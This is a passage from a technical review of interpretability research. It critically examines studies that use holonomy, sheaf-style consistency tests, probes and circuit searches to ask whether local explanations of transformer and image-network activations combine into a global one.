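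The rate at which the scores fall as the bases grow would therefore be informative. Javidnia compared bases of 16 and 32 directions for three numbers of clusters. Doubling the number of directions lowered mean holonomy in all three cases, but only by 0.007 to 0.029. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* does not go beyond 32 directions, about 1% of the space, so the size of the smallest adequate shared basis remains unknown.

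The study also doesn't search for a global explanation. It never fits one basis or one dictionary to all the clusters, so it doesn't measure global error or excess error. It compares two ways of translating between bases, not the bases' predictions. Its clusters come from the same activations as its bases, and this alone can prevent local explanations from combining.

There is also no simulation with one true set of features. One could draw artificial activations from a single normal distribution with the same overall covariance as the real ones, then cluster and analyse them in the same way. Any holonomy in these data would come from clustering, sampling noise and the restriction to 32 directions. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of the 0.554 needs any other explanation.

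Javidnia's list of limitations is more cautious than the paper's main claims. Javidnia notes that mismatch is relative to the chosen proxy, that nonlinear transports might behave differently, and that holonomy under these transports does not prove that the underlying representation has a twisted shape. The paper leaves it to future work to test whether the scores matter for any practical task.

The study shows that the main directions of variation differ between clusters, that neighbouring clusters have related directions, and that the mismatch between neighbours varies by layer and model. These results give researchers a reason to test for gluing failures by searching directly for a global explanation. However, a single, larger dictionary could still describe every cluster.

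### Loops around a single image

In January 2026, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis used holonomy to test whether a network's features rotate when an input changes slightly and then returns to its starting point. Each loop consists of 12 variants of one test image, arranged in a circle in the plane along which the 512 most similar training images vary most. For each step between neighboring variants, the method estimates a rotation from the examples whose activations are closest to the step's midpoint. It then multiplies the rotations around the circle.

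The networks are image classifiers, not transformers. One type recognises handwritten digits and has two hidden layers of 512 units. The other is ResNet-18, a standard network for photographs. In the digit classifier's first hidden layer, the average score was $6.4 \times 10^{-7}$ for circles of radius 0.10. If the entire rotation were in one plane, its angle would be about a thousandth of a degree.

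The ResNets scored between $3.0$ and $4.7 \times 10^{-7}$, depending on their training. Scores this small are hard to distinguish from rounding error, especially since the printed formula gives the identity for every network. In the paper's appendix, a loop on which the image never changes scored $3.1 \times 10^{-7}$, and networks without their nonlinear parts, which should score zero in theory, averaged $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$. The main text gives much lower values for similar controls, about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $1 \times 10^{-8}$, so the size of the rounding error is uncertain.

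Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest that these differences between training methods predict robustness. Across four methods, mean holonomy had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on images altered to fool the network. But this depends almost entirely on adversarial training, in which the network is trained on such images. Across the other three methods, the correlation is only 0.27. The adversarially trained network also classified just 12% of ordinary images correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing, but 68% of the altered ones. An error in the evaluation seems more likely than a network that improves under attack. When the researchers analysed all 20 training runs separately and controlled for accuracy on ordinary images, the correlations with accuracy under two kinds of attack fell to between 0.22 and 0.28, and neither was statistically significant.

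Their clearest result comes from two small networks for handwritten digits. When an image is shifted, the first network's features shift almost exactly with it. The second network's features follow the shift less closely because it uses pooling and zero padding. They moved one image around a square of four one-pixel shifts and obtained scores of $8.4 \times 10^{-7}$ for the first network and $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$ for the second. The larger score is far above rounding error, which is further evidence that the code differs from the printed formula. But the comparison involves only one image and one network of each kind.

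Even a reliable version of this method would not test for gluing failures, because the points on a loop are variants of one image and nobody claims a separate explanation for each. The score describes only how features change near that image. The researchers call the measure local and mention transformers only as a possible extension.

### Whether networks use their holonomy

No independent replication of either study seems to have appeared by October 2026. *What a collective can hold in common* (2026) cites both but does not test their results.

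The closest thing to a criticism comes from experiments on another kind of network. In *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?*, Grover and Bourgerie (2026) studied networks whose trainable parts include rotations between neighbouring points of a graph, so holonomy can be calculated exactly instead of estimated from activations. They trained the networks to count the triangles in a graph. The average rotation around a triangle was 0.02 radians (about 1 degree) after training on 30 graphs and 0.78 radians (about 45 degrees) after training on 3,000.

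The researchers tested whether the networks used this holonomy by replacing the rotations in trained networks with others that cancel around every loop. Errors rose sharply in networks trained on at least 1,000 graphs, but they also rose when the researchers shuffled the learned rotations between links or removed them. The trained networks thus depended on their particular rotations, but these tests don't establish that they depended on holonomy. Networks trained without rotations could even count better than those trained with them.

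The amount of holonomy in a network also did not predict how accurately the network counted, or how much accuracy it lost when the holonomy was removed. On graphs in which every point had exactly six neighbours, networks developed holonomy without learning to count. Grover and Bourgerie conclude that researchers should intervene on a geometric structure before treating it as part of a network's mechanism. Neither Javidnia nor Sevetlidis and Pavlidis made such interventions, so it is unknown whether the structures they measured affect the models' behaviour.

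## Tests of consistency across paraphrases

*Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, by Bryce Grant and Peng Wang of Case Western Reserve University, is mostly about which directions in activation space stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. (Peng Wang is not the Paul Wang whose theorems appear above.) In an appendix to the October 2026 version, Grant and Wang also address a harder question, whether language models show holonomy. They found no significant difference between loops of paraphrases and loops of shuffled sentences, whereas Javidnia read his loop scores as a sign that features change between contexts.

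### The disagreement matrix

The study covers nine models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 2 with 13 billion. Each sentence is a node in a graph, and an edge joins two sentences that mean the same thing. The value at a node is the sentence's hidden state, its activation vector at one layer averaged over all tokens. A shared projection $P$, usually found with PCA, reduces each hidden state to 128 coordinates so that the hidden states at the two ends of an edge can be compared.

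Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the projected hidden states of the $i$-th pair. The disagreement matrix for $N$ pairs is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i \Delta_i^\top.$$

For any unit vector $w$, $w^\top L w$ is the mean squared difference between paraphrases along $w$. Suppose there are two coordinates and two pairs of paraphrases, with differences $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$. Then $L$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so paraphrases differ most along the first coordinate and least along the second.

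Grant and Wang keep the 20 eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues, which they call $H^0$, and the 20 with the largest, which they call the $H^1$ directions. The first group should encode a sentence's meaning and the second its phrasing.

A direction can also have low disagreement because it is nearly constant for all sentences, so the researchers tested whether the $H^0$ directions distinguish facts. They used CounterFact, a collection of short factual statements with paraphrases, and matched each held-out paraphrase to a fact from a set with the same relation, such as countries and their capitals. With the 20 $H^0$ directions, accuracy averaged 81.6% over eight models, compared with 64.5% for the full hidden states, 51.2% for 20 random directions, and 30.5% for the 20 directions of greatest variation.

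The abstract presents this as a gain of 17.1 percentage points over LEACE, a method for erasing a concept from activations. But LEACE removes only one direction here, and its scores are identical to those of the full hidden states in all eight models, so the gain is the same as over using no method.

To test the $H^1$ directions, the researchers set the coordinates that vary most between paraphrases to zero. This changed the models' outputs 5.6 to 26.5 times as much as zeroing control coordinates did. The controls were the remaining coordinates closest in variability, but since the most variable ones were already in the test set, the control sets had only 13% to 53% as much total variability. Zeroing also removes a coordinate's average value as well as its variation, so some of the effect may be unrelated to phrasing.

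In a second test, removing the $H^1$ directions from Mistral 7B lowered the share of facts it completed correctly from 46.7% to 0%. Removing random subspaces of similar variance instead gave 47.0%. The $H^1$ directions clearly matter for completing facts, but this result doesn't show whether explanations combine.

### Pairs have no loops

A graph of separate paraphrase pairs cannot contain the kind of gluing failure that cohomology detects. One can reproduce any difference on an edge by assigning zero to one sentence and the difference to the other. No other edge touches either sentence, so these assignments cannot conflict, and the first cohomology group $H^1$ is zero for every model and every set of pairs.

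Grant and Wang state this themselves. They describe the name "$H^1$ directions" as "a mnemonic for high disagreement" and add that it does not refer to a cohomology class. They also prove that $L$ equals $P^\top C_W P$, where $C_W$ is the covariance of the differences within pairs. Anyone could calculate this matrix and its eigenvectors without sheaves.

*Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* used less careful terminology at first. It began as a workshop paper, whose abstract describes splitting activations into $H^0$ and $H^1$ subspaces "using sheaf cohomology". That paper acknowledges in a remark that $H^1$ is zero, but someone who read only the abstract would probably think the researchers had found obstructions to gluing. The October abstract does not mention cohomology or $H^1$, and calls the high-disagreement directions the "spectral complement".

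In an appendix to the workshop paper, Grant and Wang did look for nonzero cohomology. They took 20 sentences, linked those with similar GPT-2 activations, and filled in every triangle of linked sentences. They built one graph for each combination of five layers and five similarity thresholds, and 8 of the 25 graphs had a nonzero $H^1$. The nonzero dimensions were all 8 or 16, and each sentence had eight coordinates, so these graphs had one or two loops each. At the three strictest thresholds, 5 of the 15 GPT-2 graphs (33%) had loops, compared with 50% to 71% of trials with random points.

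The project page adds that deep layers of larger models have more persistent loop structure than random data. The evidence is a ratio of 1.14 in the last two layers of one model, Mistral 7B. This ratio describes the shape of a cloud of activations and does not involve explanations.

### Loops through the layers

The October version adds two constructions with loops. In the first, each sentence has one node per layer, and edges connect paraphrases within a layer and the same sentence in neighbouring layers. Each pair of paraphrases therefore forms one square between every two neighbouring layers, so $N$ pairs and $L$ layers give $N(L-1)$ independent loops, whatever the model.

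What depends on the model is the values on the edges. Let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be the coordinates of two paraphrases at one layer, after projection and centring, and $y_a$ and $y_b$ their coordinates at the next layer. Each layer has its own PCA projection, this time onto eight directions, and a fitted orthogonal matrix $Q$ translates the first layer's coordinates into the second's. The four edges of the square have the values

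$$x_b - x_a, \quad y_b - y_a, \quad y_a - Qx_a, \quad y_b - Qx_b.$$

To calculate the harmonic mass, one assigns a vector to every node so that the differences between neighbouring nodes match the edge values as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch is the harmonic part, and the harmonic mass is its squared length divided by the total squared length of the edge values. The harmonic mass is zero if the edge values add up to zero around every loop. Random edge values would give an average of 0.25 for two layers.

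Grant and Wang calculated it for six models, using 30 pairs of news sentences, and compared it with steering fragility. Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They added a random vector 0.3 times as long as a typical hidden state and counted how often the output still contained the right answer to a CounterFact prompt. They considered a model fragile if it rarely gave the right answer after this.

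| Model | Right answers under random steering (%) | Harmonic mass, 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 39.4 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.3 | 0.0001 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| Phi-2 | 27.5 | 0.033 | 0.126 | 0.109 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 | 9.1 | 0.036 | 0.107 | 0.083 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.2 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.047 | 0.028 |
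| Expected for random edge values | | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation with fragility | | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The paper reports only the first correlation, with a one-sided p-value of 0.014. The other three follow from the values in the table, with one-sided p-values of about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.18. At 16 layers, the order changes considerably. Qwen, one of the three robust models, has the largest harmonic mass, and Llama 2, the most fragile model, ranks third of five. GPT-2 drops out because it has only 12 layers.

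The fragility scores are also uncertain because they count right answers under steering without adjusting for how many the model would give without it. In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-2 gave the right answer 15.0% of the time without any intervention, compared with 46.7% for Mistral and 47.3% for Llama 2. If these rates also apply to the steering prompts, random steering left GPT-2 with about 61% of its correct answers, Mistral with 84% and Llama 2 with 9%. GPT-2 may therefore be less fragile than its score suggests. The workshop paper reported 0% for GPT-2 under every steering method, at a slightly later layer. With that value, the first correlation would be 0.84.

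Six models are too few for a reliable diagnostic, as Grant and Wang acknowledge. They also steered Llama 2 13B, which gave the right answer 32.1% of the time, but they don't report its harmonic mass. Reporting it would have provided a useful check on a seventh model, from the same family as the most fragile one.

### What harmonic mass measures

Grant and Wang intend each square to test whether moving to the next layer commutes with switching to a paraphrase. The printed formula does not test this. Going around the square, the edge values add up to

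$$(x_b - x_a) + (y_b - Qx_b) - (y_b - y_a) - (y_a - Qx_a) = (I - Q)(x_b - x_a).$$

The next layer's activations cancel, so they affect the sum only through the fitted matrix $Q$. Suppose $Q$ maps both sentences' activations to the next layer exactly, with $y_a = Qx_a$ and $y_b = Qx_b$. Moving to the next layer and switching to a paraphrase then give the same result in either order, but the sum is zero only if $Q$ leaves $x_b - x_a$ unchanged.

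As in Javidnia's formula, the sum mixes two coordinate systems, so it depends on the arbitrary signs of the PCA directions. When the two layers have identical activations and the software returns the same signs for both, $Q = I$ and the harmonic mass is 0. If the software instead returns the opposite sign for every direction in the second layer, then $Q = -I$, the sum around the square is $2(x_b - x_a)$, and the harmonic mass is 0.5 for the same model and sentences.

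Translating the first difference into the second layer's coordinates before adding does not rescue the test. The sum becomes

$$Q(x_b - x_a) + (y_b - Qx_b) - (y_b - y_a) - (y_a - Qx_a) = 0,$$

which is true for any activations and any $Q$. Harmonic mass therefore comes entirely from the change of coordinates between layers.

The paper partly acknowledges this, stating that only $I - Q$ contributes to the harmonic part and that the value depends on the PCA coordinates. The difference between models may still reflect something real, such as how much the main directions of variation change from layer to layer. Grant and Wang found that three models stayed below the other three at two, four and eight layers when they used up to 128 directions instead of eight. But all these calculations use PCA coordinates in the same way. The code is public, so one could randomly reverse the signs of the coordinates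 and repeat the calculation to see how much of the ranking remains.

### Loops through related facts

The second construction uses 60 CounterFact facts, ten from each of six relations, with five paraphrases per fact. The five paraphrases of each fact form a loop, and so do the first paraphrases of the ten facts in each relation, which gives 66 independent loops. Each sentence has its own basis of eight PCA directions. Unlike Javidnia's printed formula, this calculation multiplies the transports themselves. For random rotations, the distance of a loop's holonomy from the identity would average about 4.

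As a control, Grant and Wang shuffled which paraphrase belongs to which fact within each relation, refitted everything, and repeated this 20 times for each of four models:

| Model | Real paraphrases | Shuffled paraphrases | One-sided p | Real paraphrases, resampled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.92 | 2.78 | 0.24 | 2.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.52 | 2.42 | 0.33 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.13 | 2.84 | 0.10 | 2.78 |
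| Phi-2 | 3.01 | 2.76 | 0.24 | 2.36 |

All four models scored slightly higher with real paraphrases than with shuffled ones, but none of the differences is significant. Combining the four p-values with Fisher's method gives about 0.12, even if one treats the tests as independent.

The test had little chance of detecting a real difference. With only 20 shuffles, a model had to score higher than every one of them to reach significance. The calculation also used only 11 of the 66 loops. Most importantly, each sentence contributed only six token vectors, which span at most six dimensions and so cannot determine all eight directions of a basis. This leaves part of the basis, and therefore the transports, arbitrary. Grant and Wang note that the transports are underdetermined when there are fewer tokens than directions, which was true of every setting they tried.

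The last column of the table confirms that the choice of tokens matters. Resampling the tokens, again with six per sentence, gave values 0.34 to 0.65 lower than the main results, while real and shuffled paraphrases differ by only 0.10 to 0.29. With two tokens per sentence, the scores were between 3.1 and 4.4, so much of the measured holonomy is probably noise.

The researchers checked that their program returns almost exactly zero on artificial data without holonomy. But they don't report testing it on a deliberately planted failure, so nobody knows how large a real failure would have to be for this test to detect it.

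A significant result would also have been hard to interpret. If features keep their meaning when someone rewords a fact, loops of real paraphrases should have less holonomy than loops of different facts, but they had no less. Either the models rotate features as much between paraphrases as between different facts of the same kind, or the transports are too noisy to distinguish the two. The second explanation seems more likely, since the $H^0$ directions distinguish the same kinds of facts well. Grant and Wang suggest that the scores stay below 4 because the transports reflect the relation that the facts share. Shuffling sentences across relations would test this, but they shuffled only within each relation.

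Attempts to use the loops also failed. Requiring agreement across all paraphrases of a fact, instead of within separate pairs, raised average retrieval accuracy from 80.8% to 87.3%. But a chain of paraphrases gave nearly the same improvement as a ring. Closing the chain into a ring added 0.5 points on average, with no significant gain in any of the eight models. This is unsurprising because sentences that agree along a chain already agree at its two ends. In GPT-2, 20 directions derived from the harmonic part retrieved 36.3% of facts, compared with 49.1% for 20 random directions.

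The null result does not contradict Javidnia's positive one, because the two studies use different regions, bases and formulas, and neither distinguishes a loop failure from noise. The null result does mean that Grant and Wang have no evidence of such a failure.

### Are hidden states explanations?

Even a strong loop result would not show whether any explanations failed to combine. Hidden states are part of what an explanation should account for, and two paraphrases can have different hidden states without contradicting each other, because a model may need to record phrasing as well as meaning. Each region is also a single sentence, so no two regions share an input on which their local explanations could agree.

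The $H^0$ directions come closer to an explanation because they give a linear account of which information survives rewording. One set of 20 directions works for many held-out facts, which suggests that a fairly small global account exists for CounterFact. The same approach worked across languages in Llama 3 8B. Grant and Wang found 20 directions from 100 pairs of English and French sentences. Using these directions, they identified the correct translation among 100 new ones 76% of the time from French to English and 78% from English to French, compared with 82% and 59% using the full hidden states.

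Other results point to differences between regions. When Grant and Wang fitted the projection on news sentences, questions or deliberately confusing paraphrases instead of CounterFact facts, average accuracy on CounterFact fell from 81.6% to between 55.9% and 59.8%. This poor transfer does not establish a gluing failure. They did not report fitting one projection to all four sources together, or how well the directions fitted on each source worked on that source's sentences.

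The data could be used to test for a gluing failure. Each relation and each sentence template could define a region, so a fact about a capital in a given template would belong to both the region for capitals and the region for that template. The explanation class could be all 20-dimensional linear projections, scored by accuracy at retrieving facts. The experimenter could then proceed as with the truth probes. The search for a global projection would be approximate, so a large excess error would suggest a gluing failure but not prove one.

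### A consistency score for circuits

*Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* (Krasnovsky, 2025) proposes a score for circuits instead of hidden states. Krasnovsky suspects that a circuit's parts fit together less well when a model hallucinates. If so, a score calculated from one forward pass could indicate that an answer is unreliable.

For each connection from component $u$ to component $v$ in the circuit, let $J_{uv}$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in $u$'s activation $a_u$ affects $a_v$. The inconsistency is

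$$C = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{(u,v)} \|J_{uv}a_u - a_v\|^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_{(u,v)} \left(\|a_u\|^2 + \|a_v\|^2\right)}},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The final score is $E/(1+C)$. The quantity $E$ estimates how much more information passes through the circuit as a whole than through its parts separately, as a share of the whole. A high score is supposed to mean that the circuit is working coherently.

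The inconsistency $C$ can be large even when a circuit works correctly. Suppose two components each have an activation of 1 and a third adds them to get 2. Each derivative is 1, and each connection has a mismatch of $1 - 2 = -1$, because the formula subtracts the sum of both inputs from just one of them. This gives $C = \sqrt{2/10} \approx 0.45$. Most transformer components read the sum of many earlier outputs, so this problem would be common. Comparing each activation with the sum of all its inputs would remove it.

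Krasnovsky tested the score only on a simulated circuit with six components. The score fell as he added noise, but the published code also replaces some connections with increasingly random ones as the noise grows, which lowers $E$ by design. He proposed comparing ordinary factual questions with prompts that tend to cause hallucinations, but left this test for later work. The abstract of the journal version, from December 2025, still mentions only the simulation, and no test on a language model seems to have appeared by October 2026.

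Such a test could show whether the score predicts errors, but it would not test for gluing failures. The score combines steps of one computation on one input, which Paul Wang calls graph locality. Circuits could score well on every English prompt and every French prompt even if no single small circuit explained both sets of prompts.

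## What probe and circuit studies already show

Researchers have tested probes, circuits and small causal models on real transformers, and some of their results resemble gluing failures. None of the studies in this section measured both how well local explanations agree where they overlap and the error of the best global explanation. Most found either an explanation that stops working on new inputs or several explanations that work equally well on the same inputs.

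### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried to find out what single neurons in BERT's last layer respond to. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with dates. The top sentences from the novels described people taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear but misleading meaning for the neuron.

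Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top-activating or random sentences. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also both found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

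Part of the reason is that each dataset occupies its own part of activation space, where similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to share a topic. Some meanings carry over between datasets. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 27.0% of the neuron–word pairs tested in novels and 22.7% in one Wikipedia set. For 5.9% of pairs, it did so in the same direction in both, about twice the share expected if the two datasets were unrelated.

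This is a failure to extend, but the study did not measure agreement on overlaps because it compared no sentences that belong to two datasets. It also did not test how well "questions about songs" predicts the neuron's activation on other Quora questions, so it gives no error rates for the local explanations. An experimenter could turn this into a gluing test by defining regions by topic and format and writing a short description of the neuron for each region. They could then compare the descriptions' predictions on sentences that fall in more than one region, and search for one description of the same length that works in every region.

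### The product example in a real model

In the product example, no global probe exists because no affine function of language and format equals their product. But a probe on real activations has thousands of coordinates, and a global probe exists if one direction already encodes the product. Sam Marks tested this on LLaMA-2-13B in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*.

He took 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their 1,500 negations, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He then tested for the exclusive-or (XOR) of "Alice" and "not", which is true when exactly one of the two is present. Apart from its sign, this XOR is the product from the example, with speaker and negation in place of language and format. A linear probe trained on all four combinations classified it almost perfectly on held-out statements, although the model has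 no obvious use for it.

Some statements were in the training set while their negations were in the test set, but this leak cannot explain the result. Marks gave each statement and its negation the same speaker, so their XOR labels are opposite, and a probe that memorised cities would do worse. The regions Alice, Bob, negated and not negated therefore seem to share a global probe for this quantity.

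The result does not hold in every case. A probe that is right in three of the four cells has 75% accuracy, which is a useful reference point. When Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights, probes could still read the speaker and the negation, but their accuracy on the XOR did not exceed 75%. One reader of the post reported that probes on Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. Another reader tested an internal model on Amazon reviews, with positive or negative sentiment as the second feature. Probes read each feature with over 90% accuracy but the XOR with at most 75%.

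This last result may be the closest anyone has come to measuring a gluing failure in a language model. Among Alice's reviews, the XOR is negative sentiment, and among negative reviews, it is whether the speaker is Alice. A probe can read both. All four regions could therefore have local probes with errors of about 10% or less, while the pooled probe is wrong at least a quarter of the time. But the result was reported with low confidence, and without the errors in each cell or the agreement between local probes. The experimenter also devised the XOR for the test. If the failure is real, it shows that this model does not encode an arbitrary combination of features linearly, which matters less than a gluing failure for truth would.

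For LLaMA, whether the local explanations combine could also depend on the explanation class. Speaker is visible along the third principal component and negation along the first, but the XOR appears only from about the sixth onward. If the class contained only probes on the first five components, the local probes might still work while the global one failed. Marks published his code, so an experimenter could fit the four local probes on separate cities, measure their agreement, and report the pooled probe's error in its worst cell for each layer and number of components.

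### Why a probe can transfer badly when a global probe exists

One reader of the post suggested that XORs appear because a model computes one feature slightly differently depending on another. Let $a$ and $b$ be features with values $+1$ and $-1$. Suppose the model writes $a$ along the vector $v_+$ when $b = 1$ and along $v_-$ when $b = -1$. What it writes is then

$$a\,v_b = a\,\frac{v_+ + v_-}{2} + ab\,\frac{v_+ - v_-}{2}.$$

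Any systematic difference between $v_+$ and $v_-$ thus creates a direction for the product $ab$.

That direction can mislead a probe for $a$ itself. Suppose one coordinate of the activations contains $a$ and another contains $s \cdot ab$, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. If all training inputs have $b = 1$, the two coordinates rise and fall together, and the best probe weights them by $1$ and $s$. For inputs with $a = 1$, its average score is $1 + s^2$ when $b = 1$ but $1 - s^2$ when $b = -1$:

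| Strength $s$ of the product | Error where trained (%) | Error when $b = -1$ (%) | Error of the best global probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 38.9 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50.0 | 2.3 |

A probe can therefore fail completely in a new context even when another linear probe works in both contexts. If $s$ is above 1, the probe's ranking reverses. This would explain why Poulis and colleagues found reversed rankings for negated statements in early layers.

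Marks was puzzled that probes transfer at all. If a model encoded every XOR as strongly as the basic features, a probe trained in one context should do no better than chance in any other. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that basic features are probably encoded more strongly than their combinations. The row for $s = 0.5$ shows the effect of this difference, as the probe gets worse in the new context but still works.

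Marks found that a truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but that transfer from ordinary to negated statements was worse. Bürger and colleagues found one direction that works for both ordinary and negated statements, so the worse transfer is not evidence of a gluing failure. Neither study measured whether separately trained probes agree on shared inputs. Marks's data would allow this test, since each statement has both a speaker and a negation label.

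### Many circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, show that two explanations of the same inputs can have little in common. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that choose the right name in sentences about John and Mary like those Miller and colleagues used. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty on reusing its edges. The two circuits contain 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges and share only 96. Each circuit got every test sentence right with all other edges cut. Méloux and others also studied non-unique explanations, but in much simpler models.

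*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses "sheaf" to mean a part of a model that performs a task on its own. This usage is unrelated to sheaf theory and involves no regions, restriction maps or gluing conditions. The first version of the paper, *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024), calls the same objects circuits. Requiring them to work alone is a strict test, since Yu and colleagues found that circuits from earlier methods often did little better than chance once the rest of the model was cut.

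The circuits that Chen and colleagues found are less independent than their small overlap suggests. The first and second circuits share 96 edges, about twice the 46 that random sets of the same sizes would share. In 20 searches, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, whereas random sets would have none in common. Those 11 edges alone choose the right name over 90% of the time. Deleting the first circuit from the model lowers accuracy to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remain. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits or the other edges left in the model interfere.

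The researchers reduced the 11 edges to three, which give the right answer 86.7% of the time. These form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and one late attention head to the output. The path supplies the head's content input but not the inputs that determine which words it attends to, so the head should attend to all words equally. Because each sentence contains the wrong name twice and the right name once, the circuit may work by counting names. Sentences that mention both names equally often would test this.

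Deleting any one of the three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so Chen and colleagues conclude that none of them is necessary. Deleting any two lowers accuracy to about 31%. In the three-edge circuit, however, every edge is necessary, because deleting one disconnects the output from the input.

One of their results does look like a failure to combine. A sentence can introduce the names as "John and Mary" or as "Mary and John". When Chen and colleagues excluded the three edges from the search, they still found working circuits for each order separately, using less than 3.5% of all edges, but they found no circuit for both orders together with an accuracy above 80%.

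This does not yet show a gluing failure, because the two orders have no sentences in common, so their circuits agree trivially, and a better search might find a joint circuit. The ban is also artificial, since circuits allowed to use the three banned edges handle both orders perfectly. A proper test could add a second attribute, such as whether the sentence is about a gift or a message, to get four overlapping regions. The experimenter would then search for a circuit for each region and for all regions together, with the same edge limit and no banned edges.

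How much circuits overlap also depends on the method and on what they have to reproduce:

| Search method for the name task | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP, right name only | 987 | 20 | 99.95 |
| DiscoGP, right name only, with overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 99.59 |
| Edge Pruning, right name only | 320 | 35 | 98.65 |
| Edge Pruning, all next-token probabilities | 499 | 226 | 96.95 |

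When circuits found with Edge Pruning only have to choose the right name, about 11% of an average circuit's edges appear in every circuit. That share rises to 45% when the circuits have to match the model's full output. Comparing circuits across regions therefore requires the same kind of baseline as comparing feature dictionaries.

Chen and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that circuits with little overlap exist. They treat the model's output as a sum of contributions from its edges. The number of subsets grows so fast with the number of edges that some very different subsets have nearly the same sum. The prediction stays the same if no token's score changes by more than $\delta$ and the top token leads by more than $2\delta$.

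They add in their proof section that a circuit faithful on a whole task is equally faithful on any part of it. This is not true when faithfulness is measured by average accuracy, because a circuit that is 5 points less accurate than the model overall can be 50 points less accurate on a region with a tenth of the inputs.

### A unique description that is hard to read

If circuits are not unique, one can look for some other description of the model that is. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, treat the layers of a transformer as steps in time. They choose a list $\Psi$ of functions of the activations $h_\ell$ and fit matrices $A$ and $B$ that predict the functions' values one layer later:

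$$\Psi(h_{\ell+1}) \approx A\,\Psi(h_\ell) + B\,u_\ell,$$

where $u_\ell$ is what the attention layer adds. If someone else uses the functions $S\Psi$ instead, for an invertible matrix $S$, then $A$ becomes $SAS^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues. Dhor and Chen prove that one can estimate these eigenvalues with an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the error shrank at almost exactly this rate.

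The eigenvalues of $A$ depend only on the model only if the list of functions is closed, meaning that applying a layer to any function in its span gives another function in the span. Otherwise $A$ is the best approximation, and its eigenvalues can also depend on the chosen functions and texts.

Even when the eigenvalues are unique, they are not necessarily easy to interpret. Their corresponding directions predicted the effects of ablations on the name task better than random directions did, but worse than principal components. Dhor and Chen conclude that the eigenvalues are a fingerprint of the model, "not a legible decomposition".

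A unique set of eigenvalues also doesn't show whether local explanations combine. Suppose a diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.5 describes English text, and one with entries 0.5 and 0.9 describes French text. The eigenvalues are identical, but no single matrix describes both languages. Dhor and Chen did not compare regions this way, but their method would suit a gluing test. One could fit $A$ and $B$ on each of several overlapping regions, compare the pairs' predictions on shared inputs, and then fit one pair to all the data. Because the fit is a least-squares problem, the search for a global explanation would be exact.

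### Causal models joined by a switch

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, combined several explanations that work on different inputs into one. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ between 1 and 10, and tested several causal models of how it does this. One model calculates $x + y$ first and then adds $z$. Others start with a different pair or keep the numbers separate.

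They tested each causal model with the interventions used in causal abstraction. Each intervention replaced a 256-dimensional part of the activations for one problem with the values from a second. For example, suppose the first problem is $1 + 2 + 3$ and the second is $4 + 5 + 7$. If the replaced part contains $x + y$, the network should now answer $(4 + 5) + 3 = 12$. A causal model's faithfulness is the share of these interventions whose result it predicts correctly.

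The causal models that keep the numbers separate were accurate up to layer 4. By layer 11, the network had added all three numbers. Between those layers, each causal model predicted only some of the interventions correctly, so Pîslar and colleagues assigned different inputs to different models. Their procedure finds the model that covers the most inputs at a required level of faithfulness, assigns it those inputs, and repeats this with the remaining inputs. Any still left over go to a trivial model that specifies no intermediate steps.

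Pîslar and colleagues build on *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), which looked for the largest set of examples where one causal model passes every intervention between any two examples. Their method uses an average success rate instead, so a single failed intervention no longer disqualifies an input.

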